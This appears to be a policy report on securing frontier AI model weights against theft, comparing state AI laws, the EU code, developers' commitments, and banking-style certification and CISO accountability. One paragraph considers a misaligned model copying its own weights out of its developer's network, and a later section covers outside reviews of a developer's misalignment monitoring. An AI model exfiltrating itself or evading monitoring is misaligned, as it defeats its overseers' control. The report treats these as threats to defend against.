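AI-assisted hacking makes SL2 less reassuring than it was in 2024. With AI, attackers in each of RAND's classes can do more with the same people, time and money. RAND listed 38 attack routes and marked seven that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the search for unknown software flaws, which may have changed the most, since Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found thousands of them by May 2026.

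RAND gave OC2 attackers a score of 2 for finding and exploiting a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, and OC3 attackers a 4. Suppose AI now lets one capable hacker with $10,000 do as well as a criminal syndicate did in 2024. The measures on RAND's SL2 list might then no longer stop the OC2 attackers they were meant for, because installing updates doesn't fix an undiscovered flaw. If a regulator fixed the SL2 list in law, the required measures would provide less protection every year as attackers improved.

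Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and frontier developers have access to their own models before anyone else does. Nevo still expects attackers to benefit first, because they can try a new tool at once while defenders have to evaluate it, approve it and install it across many systems. AI does less to replace a state's other advantages, such as recruited employees, physical operations and access built up over decades. Criminals may therefore catch up with states in software attacks well before they match them in these other areas.

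A misaligned model might also try to copy its own weights out of the developer's network. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat and expect most defences against states to help against it as well. Limits on outgoing data are especially useful because they slow down theft by a spy, a criminal, an employee or the model itself, even if nobody has noticed it.

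## What must frontier developers already do to protect weights?

Large frontier developers must tell the public how they protect their weights, and then do what they said. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring this, but none requires any particular control or level of security. A developer that planned to defend only against ordinary criminals could probably comply, as long as it described its plans accurately and carried them out.

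### Which developers and which weights

The laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power. The 2026 amendment switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

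Only large developers have to publish anything about security. A lab with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without disclosing how it protects the weights. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model it deploys and report certain incidents. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford strong security, but it doesn't measure how much damage a thief could do with the model.

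California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

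The framework must cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois copied this clause. The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the laws don't name a standard the developer has to meet.

New York requires slightly more than California. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical, and they may be in practice, but New York's wording gives officials a better argument against a framework that covers security in two vague sentences.

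The laws don't define "unreleased". It might mean weights that the developer hasn't given to the public, which would include the weights of nearly every commercial model that customers reach over the internet. Or it might mean only the weights of models that haven't launched yet, in which case a developer could leave out the copies that serve customers, which are among the hardest to protect. The first reading seems better, because the laws use a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. But they also require developers to publish each model's "release date", which suggests that a model is released when it launches.

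### The duty to follow what it publishes

A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't comply with its own framework. For example, if the framework says two people must approve every transfer of weights and an engineer moves a copy alone, the state could seek a penalty even if nobody stole anything. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

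This duty also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a company commits to a hardware limit on outgoing data at every site, the state can penalise it when one site lacks the limit, whereas a commitment to "appropriate measures" leaves the state very little to enforce.

A developer can also weaken its promises without anyone's approval. It must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making it, so the public might not learn about the change for a month.

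Developers may redact whatever they need to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed public account of a developer's defences would help an intelligence service plan a theft. But redaction may also leave outsiders unable to judge the part of the framework that deals with weights.

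California and Illinois partly make up for this by protecting whistleblowers. In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, and the employer may not retaliate. This would probably protect a security engineer who knew the company was ignoring its published rules on weights. New York's law has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster.

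The table compares the three laws.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Required security level | None | None | None |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year, from January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
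| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

These penalties are small for large developers. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Order Express, the small money transmitter, paid at least 3.3% of its revenue. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, but the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%. The laws don't specify whether a lapse that lasts a year is one violation or many, so the total could be higher if a court counted each day or each unprotected copy as a separate violation.

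### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is also the first to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework and whatever else it reasonably needs. It then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, on any material deviations, and on the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate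 Frontier AI* (2026) describes these rules.

Illinois is stricter about auditor independence than Part 500, which lets a Class A company use its own internal auditors. The financial industry has objected that unfamiliar outside auditors make mistakes, and this concern may be stronger for AI, where few firms have done such audits.

A more basic limitation is that the audit tests compliance, not whether the security is good enough. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a framework that was never meant to stop a nation-state. The law also calls for auditors with experience employing or hiring experts in "the safety of frontier models", but doesn't mention computer security expertise. Someone good at testing whether a model will help build a weapon may not be good at finding a forgotten copy of its weights. Latham & Watkins suggests that cybersecurity auditors could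 acquire the AI expertise before 2028, which seems more promising than having AI safety experts learn cybersecurity.

Audits also let more people learn how a developer protects its weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) therefore lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Redacting the state's copy is a sensible precaution against theft from its files, but it leaves officials heavily dependent on the auditor's judgement.

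### What the Department's new office can do

In New York, DIGIT, the Department's new AI office, registers developers, receives reports and can write rules. The Attorney General sues developers that fail to publish a proper framework, break their own framework, make false statements or don't report incidents. The amended text gives DIGIT only a small part in enforcement, although the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes DIGIT as the law's enforcer.

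DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week later the Attorney General announced a unit to pursue violations of AI safety laws, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

To register, a developer files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. The statement doesn't have to describe the developer's security. The ownership list could be somewhat useful, since RAND recommends vetting investors at SL4. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A publicly traded one has to name only owners with 50% or more, so a foreign state could hold a large minority stake without appearing on the list.

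Registration is much weaker than a bank licence. A large developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in New York without filing the statement and paying its share of the office's costs, but the law sets no security standard that it must meet before registering. If a developer doesn't file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, DIGIT can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

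DIGIT also lacks much of the authority the Department uses against banks. Under Part 500, the Department can examine a firm, bring charges and negotiate the penalty itself. The RAISE Act doesn't expressly allow DIGIT to inspect a developer's systems, and DIGIT can't fine a developer for ignoring its own security promises. It can pass what it learns to the Attorney General, who would have to bring a civil action.

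It is less clear whether DIGIT can require security controls. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", and Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad. California's agency, by contrast, can make rules only on a narrow point about federal reporting standards. But section 1429 also mentions additional "reporting or publication requirements", and its examples all concern information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, also illustrates the power with reporting requirements.

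A rule that ordered developers to install hardware limits on outgoing data would therefore be open to challenge. A developer could argue that the legislature asked developers to describe their security practices but let them choose those practices. The legislature's stated aim, "to create more transparency", would support that argument. DIGIT could reply that the phrase "as needed" must have some effect, but it would be risky to base a security regime on that phrase.

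DIGIT has a much stronger legal basis for asking for information. It could require each developer to state which class of attacker its defences should stop and whether "unreleased" weights include the copies that serve customers. Section 1429 also mentions sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT could use this to ask for unredacted security sections, though it would then have to protect them from the same intelligence services that developers defend against.

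State officials have shown some interest in going beyond disclosure. Spangler reported that in September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The same doubt about DIGIT's authority would apply to such a requirement, so a new law from the legislature would be safer.

### The European Union's code

The European Union comes closer to requiring specific controls. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

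Under the code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The first two groups resemble RAND's OC3, so the minimum is roughly SL3. The code doesn't list foreign intelligence services, though a leading developer could hardly claim it didn't expect them.

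The code then lists measures for meeting the goal. The developer keeps a register of every device that stores weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and uses confidential computing where appropriate. It also checks the backgrounds of staff who could access the weights and has outsiders review its security. A developer can substitute another measure that meets the same goal, much as a bank's CISO can approve some substitutes under Part 500. It can also phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

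The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can impose them from August 2026. Even €15 million is many times New York's maximum for a first violation.

### What the developers promise

The major developers had published security commitments before any of the state laws took effect. The table describes the 2025 versions of these commitments, and later versions may differ.

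| Developer and document | Promise about weights | Attacker or level named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | A stricter standard, called ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, corporate spies and some insiders, but not states that specifically target Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Stronger security controls for models that reach "High" capability | None on RAND's scale |
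| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommended levels that rise with a model's capabilities | SL2 to SL4 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Only a small team can use a high-risk model, with protection against hacking and theft | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security sufficient to prevent theft of critical model information | A "motivated non-state actor" |

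Only Google DeepMind's document uses RAND's levels, and it reserves SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It presents the levels as recommendations whose value depends on other developers adopting similar protection. Anthropic and xAI acknowledge that the defences they describe do not extend to a determined state attacker. OpenAI's and Meta's documents are harder to assess because they don't say which attackers the defences should stop.

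When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Part 500 doesn't require such a limit, and the attackers Anthropic chose to defend against might suggest it would do less.

Developers have weakened some of their commitments. Shortly before activating its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against insiders who already had access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3 in this respect, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it couldn't meet its safety standards.

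The state laws would let a developer make similar changes to the framework it publishes under them, as long as it published the new version and gave its reasons. A developer can also keep an ambitious voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. The state could then punish false statements about the voluntary policy, but would find it harder to punish a developer for failing to follow the policy.

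### Disclosure or minimum controls?

Part 500 and the state AI laws both call for a company to assess its own risks and write down what it will do, but Part 500 also sets a minimum. A bank has to use MFA and run yearly penetration tests even if it concludes in its risk assessment that neither is worthwhile. A developer that reached the same conclusion about its weights could say so in its framework and skip both.

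The main argument for disclosure is that fixed rules go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's experience lends this some support. The Department formally proposed its Part 500 amendment in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last of the new duties took effect three years later, whereas a developer can rewrite its framework in weeks.

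Disclosure may also help regulators learn what works. The best ways to protect weights are still being developed, and a rule written too early might lock in the wrong design or make developers spend money they would have used better elsewhere. Published frameworks let customers, investors and other developers compare approaches, as far as the redactions allow.

But this argument is much stronger for advanced measures than for basic ones. Chips that protect weights while they are in use are changing quickly, so a detailed rule about them could soon be obsolete. In three years, developers will probably still need to know where every copy of the weights is, limit who can access it, and have more than one person approve a transfer. A legislature could write a few requirements like these into law and leave the rest to the developers' frameworks.

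Disclosure is also a weak way to protect the public, which would bear much of the loss from a theft. It works well when customers can recognise poor security and take their business elsewhere. But customers can't see most of a developer's security, and many would choose a better or cheaper model even if they could. Competition also pushes developers to spend less on security, as OpenAI's provision about its rivals implies. A minimum security standard for all developers would remove some of that pressure.

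A minimum that the leading developers already meet would mainly keep them from falling below it. To hinder a foreign intelligence service, the law would have to require something closer to SL3 now and set a date for SL4, so that developers had a reason to order the necessary hardware and buildings early.

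## Would a signed annual certification make weights safer?

A signed annual certification would probably make weights slightly safer, mainly by getting senior people to check that basic controls exist. It would help more if independent experts tested the controls and reported what they found. New York firms have had to sign such statements since 2018, and the Department of Financial Services has repeatedly found such statements to be wrong. Certification is harder for weights because an executive can honestly certify that a control is in place, but not that it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

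### What the firm signs

By 15 April each year, covered entities must file one of two statements about the previous calendar year under Section 500.17(b). One is a certification that the firm "materially complied" with Part 500 during that year. NYDFS requires the firm to base the certification on data and documents good enough to "accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance.

A firm that can't certify compliance must instead file an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The acknowledgment must identify every section with which the firm did not materially comply, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timeline for repairs or confirm that they are complete.

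The firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO sign the certification. If there is no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. The firm keeps its supporting evidence for five years, including a record of every system or process that needed material improvement and what the firm did about it. As Paul Hastings notes, the firm doesn't have to submit this evidence, but the Department can ask to see it.

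The original certification was weaker. On NYDFS's *Certification of Compliance* form, the board or a senior officer certified compliance "to the best of" their knowledge, after reviewing documents "as necessary", so a signer whom nobody had told about a problem could sign honestly. The text of the amended rule does not limit the certification to what the signer knows, and it requires evidence.

The rule doesn't define material compliance. If a bank had MFA on every system from February to December but not in January, it might argue that it materially complied for the year, even though section 500.20 treats a material failure lasting 24 hours as a violation. That vagueness is tolerable in banking but would be a serious flaw in a rule for weights, because a thief with a fast connection can copy a two-terabyte file in an afternoon.

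### How a signature is supposed to help

The case for certification depends on four claims:

1. An executive who has to sign will ask whether the firm complies.
2. Asking will reveal the gaps.
3. The firm will fix the gaps it finds.
4. The regulator will catch and punish false statements often enough to make signers careful.

The Department's settlements give some reason to doubt each of them. But most of the settlements involve firms where something had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often a certification led a firm to fix a problem.

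Executives evidently don't always ask for evidence before they sign. According to the National Law Review, the Department found Healthplex's certifications for 2018 to 2021 improper. Healthplex lost MFA on its email only when it changed systems in 2021, so the certifications for 2018 to 2020 were presumably improper for another reason, most likely that Healthplex had no policy for deleting old data. Anyone who had asked to see the policy before signing would have learned that there wasn't one.

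A signer who accepts a superficial answer also learns little by asking. An executive at Order Express who asked for the risk assessment would have received one, but it was inadequate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) notes that the Department treated the poor assessment and the security programme built on it as separate violations.

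Residential Mortgage Services avoided learning how bad its breach was. An employee approved an intruder's login requests four times, although she knew she wasn't trying to log in. The firm blocked the intruder and did nothing more. It never checked whether the employee's mailbox contained customers' data, yet it certified its compliance for that year. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) adds that the firm lacked a comprehensive risk assessment.

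Firms don't always fix the gaps they find, either, as OneMain's unheeded audit findings showed.

The Department does charge firms with false certification, but usually after it has proved another violation. Firms certify that they complied, so any material violation tends to make the certification false. At Residential Mortgage Services, an unreported breach was enough to do so. None of the Department's settlements seems to rest on a false certification alone, and the three violations in the Order Express case did not include false certification. In practice the charge adds to a penalty but doesn't seem to help the Department find the problem, since Healthplex's false statements were discovered only after a thief had read its email.

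There seems to be no public count of the firms that acknowledge noncompliance, though one would be useful. If only a handful of the more than 3,000 firms the Department oversees admitted a material gap each year, many others would probably be certifying compliance too readily. The Department could publish the total without naming any firm.

### Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Researchers have studied a similar requirement in accounting much more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Section 404 also requires companies and their auditors to report each year on internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate. For example, a control might prevent the same employee from both approving and sending a payment. A serious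 defect in these controls is called a "material weakness".

Such reports are hard to verify because a company with no weakness looks the same as one that hides its weakness. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that later corrected their accounts and that had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness at the time, and the share declined over the years studied. Most of the others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

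At that rate, a clean report would tell us little. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a material weakness and 32.4% of those disclose it, while the sound companies all report that their controls work. About 34 weak companies and 50 sound ones then file clean reports. The chance that a company with a clean report has a material weakness is 34/84, or about 40%, compared with 50% before the report. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that never had to correct their accounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

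They also found that larger companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to disclose their weaknesses. Leading AI developers are large and need enormous amounts of capital. More encouragingly, companies disclosed more often when their auditors put in more effort.

Companies that honestly disclosed weaknesses also fared worse. In later research with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber compared 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had disclosed a material weakness beforehand. Those 134 were about 6% more likely than the rest to face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action. Their top managers were 15 to 26% more likely to lose their jobs. The likely explanation, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*,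 is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it.

Part 500 creates a similar incentive. An acknowledgment is a signed list of the firm's own violations, and the Department has refused to promise leniency to firms that file one. A regulator that wanted AI developers to report honestly would have to penalize a false certification clearly more heavily than the gap an honest acknowledgment would have disclosed.

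The reports still seem useful when companies disclose their weaknesses, but too many companies don't. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) covered a study that treats a disclosed weakness as a useful warning of fraud. Ege, who co-wrote the study, argued that legislators should think hard before cutting back the audit requirement.

A false certification is harder to detect for model weights than for financial accounts. False accounts often come to light eventually, when the company runs out of cash or has to correct its figures. If someone steals weights in secret, nobody may ever find out that the certification was wrong.

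### Evidence from defence contractors

American defence contractors are closer to AI developers in one respect, because foreign intelligence services want their files. For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the federal standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information. Government assessors checked only some of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). CMMC was supposed to change this. Contractors would assess themselves in the first phase, and many would need an assessment by an approved outside organisation in the second.

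The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026, after small and medium-sized businesses complained about the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers may now require only self-assessments, although contractors must still meet the underlying security standard. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

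Surveys suggest that contractors' self-assessments are too generous:

- Scores had reached a record high by August 2026, while contractors themselves doubted that the scores were accurate, as Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported.
- Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* found that 96% of contractors were confident their score would survive scrutiny. Only 29% passed a check that included having a current score on file.
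- A 2025 industry report cited by ExecutiveGov found that 69% claimed compliance on the basis of their own assessment, and that 30% had been through a validated outside check.

The first two findings conflict on how confident contractors are, and Kiteworks sells compliance products, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The gap between 69% and 30% also doesn't measure the rate of false claims, because many of those contractors may comply even though no one has checked. Still, these surveys seem to give regulators good reason not to rely on self-assessment alone.

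Outside assessors need checking too. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not effectively ensured that assessment organisations were eligible before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). Five recommendations were still unresolved when the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) appeared. Qualified assessors would probably be even scarcer for AI developers, since few people have designed or attacked a system at SL4.

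The main objection to outside assessment is its cost, which matters much less for AI because a fee that hurts a small machine shop is trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. But the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticised CMMC for focusing on a single point in time, and that criticism applies to AI developers too. They change their systems constantly, so a statement signed in April about the previous year may describe machines that no longer hold the weights.

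Contractors also risk liability under the federal False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that lie to get paid. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) argues that this risk has grown now that self-assessment is the main means of enforcement. AI developers would not face the same risk from a New York certification because the state doesn't pay them to protect their weights, so New York would need a penalty of its own.

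### What a developer could truthfully certify

Suppose New York required a yearly certification of weight security. A developer at SL3 might truthfully sign something like this (the details are invented):

> In 2027 we kept every stored copy of our most capable model's weights on the 12 machines in our inventory. Staff could use the weights only through software that restricts copying, and two people approved every transfer. From March to June an outside team with our source code and $1 million tried to steal the weights. It succeeded once, and we closed that route on 20 June. We built these defences to stop criminal groups and insiders, and we do not claim that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

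At SL5 the statement might be:

> In 2029 we kept all copies of the weights, except those serving customers, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware held outgoing data below 100 kilobytes a second. Nobody entered the rooms unsupervised. We maintained eight layers of security that we believe are independent, and outside experts searched for a year without finding a way through them. We know of no theft, but we do not know whether one of the most capable states could steal the weights or already has.

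An auditor could check almost everything in these statements by counting machines, reading approval logs and measuring the data rate. Some of it would still take judgement, such as deciding whether two layers of security are independent. They aren't if both rely on the same chip and it has a flaw nobody knows about.

A claim to resist attack by a state is different because it depends on the attacker's tools, which the signer hasn't seen. To be sure, the signer would have to rule out every route to the weights, including those only the attacker knows. The signer can't rely on the absence of known thefts either. If the deadline had fallen in November 2020, the 36 New York firms with the Russian backdoor Sunburst on their systems could all have honestly certified that they knew of no such intrusion.

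A developer that certified "we are at SL5" would therefore be vouching for a result it can't verify. A regulator should ask it to certify specific measures and treat any statement about which attackers it can stop as a design aim.

### How much can testing prove?

Adversarial testing, in which experts try to steal the weights with the developer's permission, is the best available evidence about results. It works much better for SL3 than for higher levels. RAND's lowest score for an attack route is a chance of success of at most 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 20%, a developer would need about 14 independent attempts to all fail, each as well resourced as the real attacker. If the true chance is 20%, the probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 14 attempts.

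| Level | Maximum cost of one attempt by the matching attacker | Maximum cost of 14 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| SL4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| SL5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

A large developer could afford the SL3 tests. Nobody will pay for the SL5 tests, and there probably aren't enough specialists to run them.

A developer can save money by giving the testers its designs or initial access to its network, as RAND recommends at SL3. But testers can't lawfully blackmail an employee or break into an unwilling supplier. The attempts also wouldn't be independent if the same team made all of them. The numbers therefore overstate what a run of failed attacks can prove.

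A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it proves that a route exists. Developers should therefore have to report in the certification every test attack that succeeds and what they did next. They would also be tempted to hire a weak testing team, so the regulator should have to approve their choice. The Department has some experience with this, since it required Healthplex to use an auditor it had approved.

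### Would an acknowledgment help thieves?

The banks' trade associations had good reason to warn that an acknowledgment of noncompliance could help a thief. It may even give the date by which the firm expects to fix a gap, so a thief could estimate how long the gap will stay open. Under the original rule, according to NYDFS, such filings are subject to the exemptions from disclosure in state and federal law. Those exemptions can keep journalists and competitors from obtaining a filing, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it.

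The danger is greater for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If one of five acknowledged noncompliance and the other four certified compliance, a thief who learned only that would know which developer to target first.

Part 500 already contains part of the solution, since firms keep their detailed evidence on their own premises. For weights, the acknowledgment could stay there too. The developer would tell the regulator only that an acknowledgment existed, and officials would read it at the developer's offices, much as Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site. This would be less convenient for officials, and they would need enough technical staff to make the visits worthwhile.

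### What outside reviewers can see

Readers of a company's public statement can miss weaknesses in its safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

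The review covered misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, not theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security for less than a page in its part on misalignment, as one of several ways to block a misbehaving model. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the review about how well Anthropic's weights are protected from spies. The review is relevant because, in weight security too, the developer has good reasons to withhold the most informative evidence.

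Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. A regulator shouldn't allow a developer to veto a review of its weight security. METR had better terms for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of its report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

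Similar terms would suit weight security. A reviewer could examine the network designs and the results of attempted thefts, then publish a judgement on whether they support the signed certification, without revealing details that could help a thief.

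## Would holding the security chief accountable make weights safer?

Holding the security chief accountable would probably make weights safer if it meant giving them authority over access to the weights and having them report directly to the board. Personal penalties would do much less, and they might discourage the person who knows most about a developer's weaknesses from writing them down. Part 500 requires firms to appoint a CISO and keep the board informed. But the Department dropped a proposal to guarantee the CISO's authority, and it doesn't seem to have penalised any individual CISO.

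### What section 500.4 requires

NYDFS's amended rule defines a CISO as a qualified person who oversees and implements the firm's security programme and enforces its security policy. The CISO can work for the firm, an affiliate or an outside provider. A firm that uses an outside provider remains responsible for compliance and must name a senior member of its own staff to oversee the provider.

Outsourcing the security chief's role makes sense for a small insurer that can't afford a full-time expert. It would suit a frontier developer poorly, because an outsider would have less influence over researchers and the provider would become another target for anyone who wanted the weights.

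At least once a year, the CISO must give the board a written report on the firm's material risks, the effectiveness of its programme and any material incidents. Since the 2023 amendment, the report must also include plans for fixing material inadequacies. A board committee can receive it, according to NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*.

The CISO must also report material problems in a "timely" way between annual reports. The June 2023 draft required the CISO to report them to the board or its equivalent, as BakerHostetler's *NYDFS Issues Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation* shows. The final text lets the CISO tell a senior officer instead. This significantly weakens the rule, because the senior officer might be the executive who caused the problem. The Department had argued, in a passage Levine quotes, that reporting directly to the board works better than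 reporting through an intermediary.

The rules also require directors to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though they can rely on advisers. Directors must review management's reports regularly and confirm that management has allocated enough resources to security.

### Authority, reporting and liability

"Accountability" can mean that a named person has the authority to fix problems, must tell the board about them, or faces a penalty when something goes wrong. Part 500 has mainly delivered the duty to tell the board.

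The Department tried to guarantee the CISO's authority in its June 2023 draft, which defined a CISO as someone with "adequate authority" to manage cyber risks, including the ability to direct sufficient resources to security. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute objected in an August 2023 letter to the Department, arguing that underfunding is often not the CISO's fault and that the wording could misplace the blame. The Department had already said that the CISO would not have a "blank check" and would still go through the normal budget process. The final rule omits the wording and leaves it to the board to check resources.

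The trade associations were right that a CISO shouldn't take the blame for a budget somebody else sets. But removing the CISO's authority doesn't solve that problem, because the CISO still has to run the programme. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that security heads often aren't among a firm's most senior executives, and that many report to the chief information, technology or risk officer. A CISO in that position may have to ask for money from the person whose projects the security work would delay.

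The First American case shows that having a chief information security officer (CISO) can achieve little. In its charges, NYDFS alleged that managers told the board in April 2018 that, in a sample of 1,000 documents staff had not marked as sensitive, 30% contained private data. That December, the company's own testers found the flaw that exposed its documents online. The company assigned the fix to a new employee with little security experience, who never received the testers' report. After a journalist revealed the exposure in 2019, security staff recommended restricting the system to logged-in users, but senior management refused. When investigators asked why the company hadn't added other controls, the CISO said those controls were not her department's responsibility.

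In March 2021 the Department added a charge that the CISO had not told the board about the "deeply flawed state" of the company's system for fixing vulnerabilities, as Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021) reports. It charged the company, not the CISO. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with title insurance company for $1 million* (2023) mentions failures of policy and access control but not the reports to the board, so the charge seems to have gone untested.

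If the allegations are right, the board should have been told more than it was. But the board had known about the unmarked documents for a year before the exposure became public, and security staff later failed to persuade management to restrict access. This suggests that a duty to report does little unless someone with authority acts on the reports.

All 15 consent orders that NYDFS lists up to January 2024 are with companies, and the settlements announced since then also name only companies. Residential Mortgage Services paid the penalty in its case, although its CISO had personally certified compliance, according to Jones Day (2021). Firms may have dismissed or demoted CISOs after a settlement, but there seems to be no public record of how often.

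### What personal liability has done elsewhere

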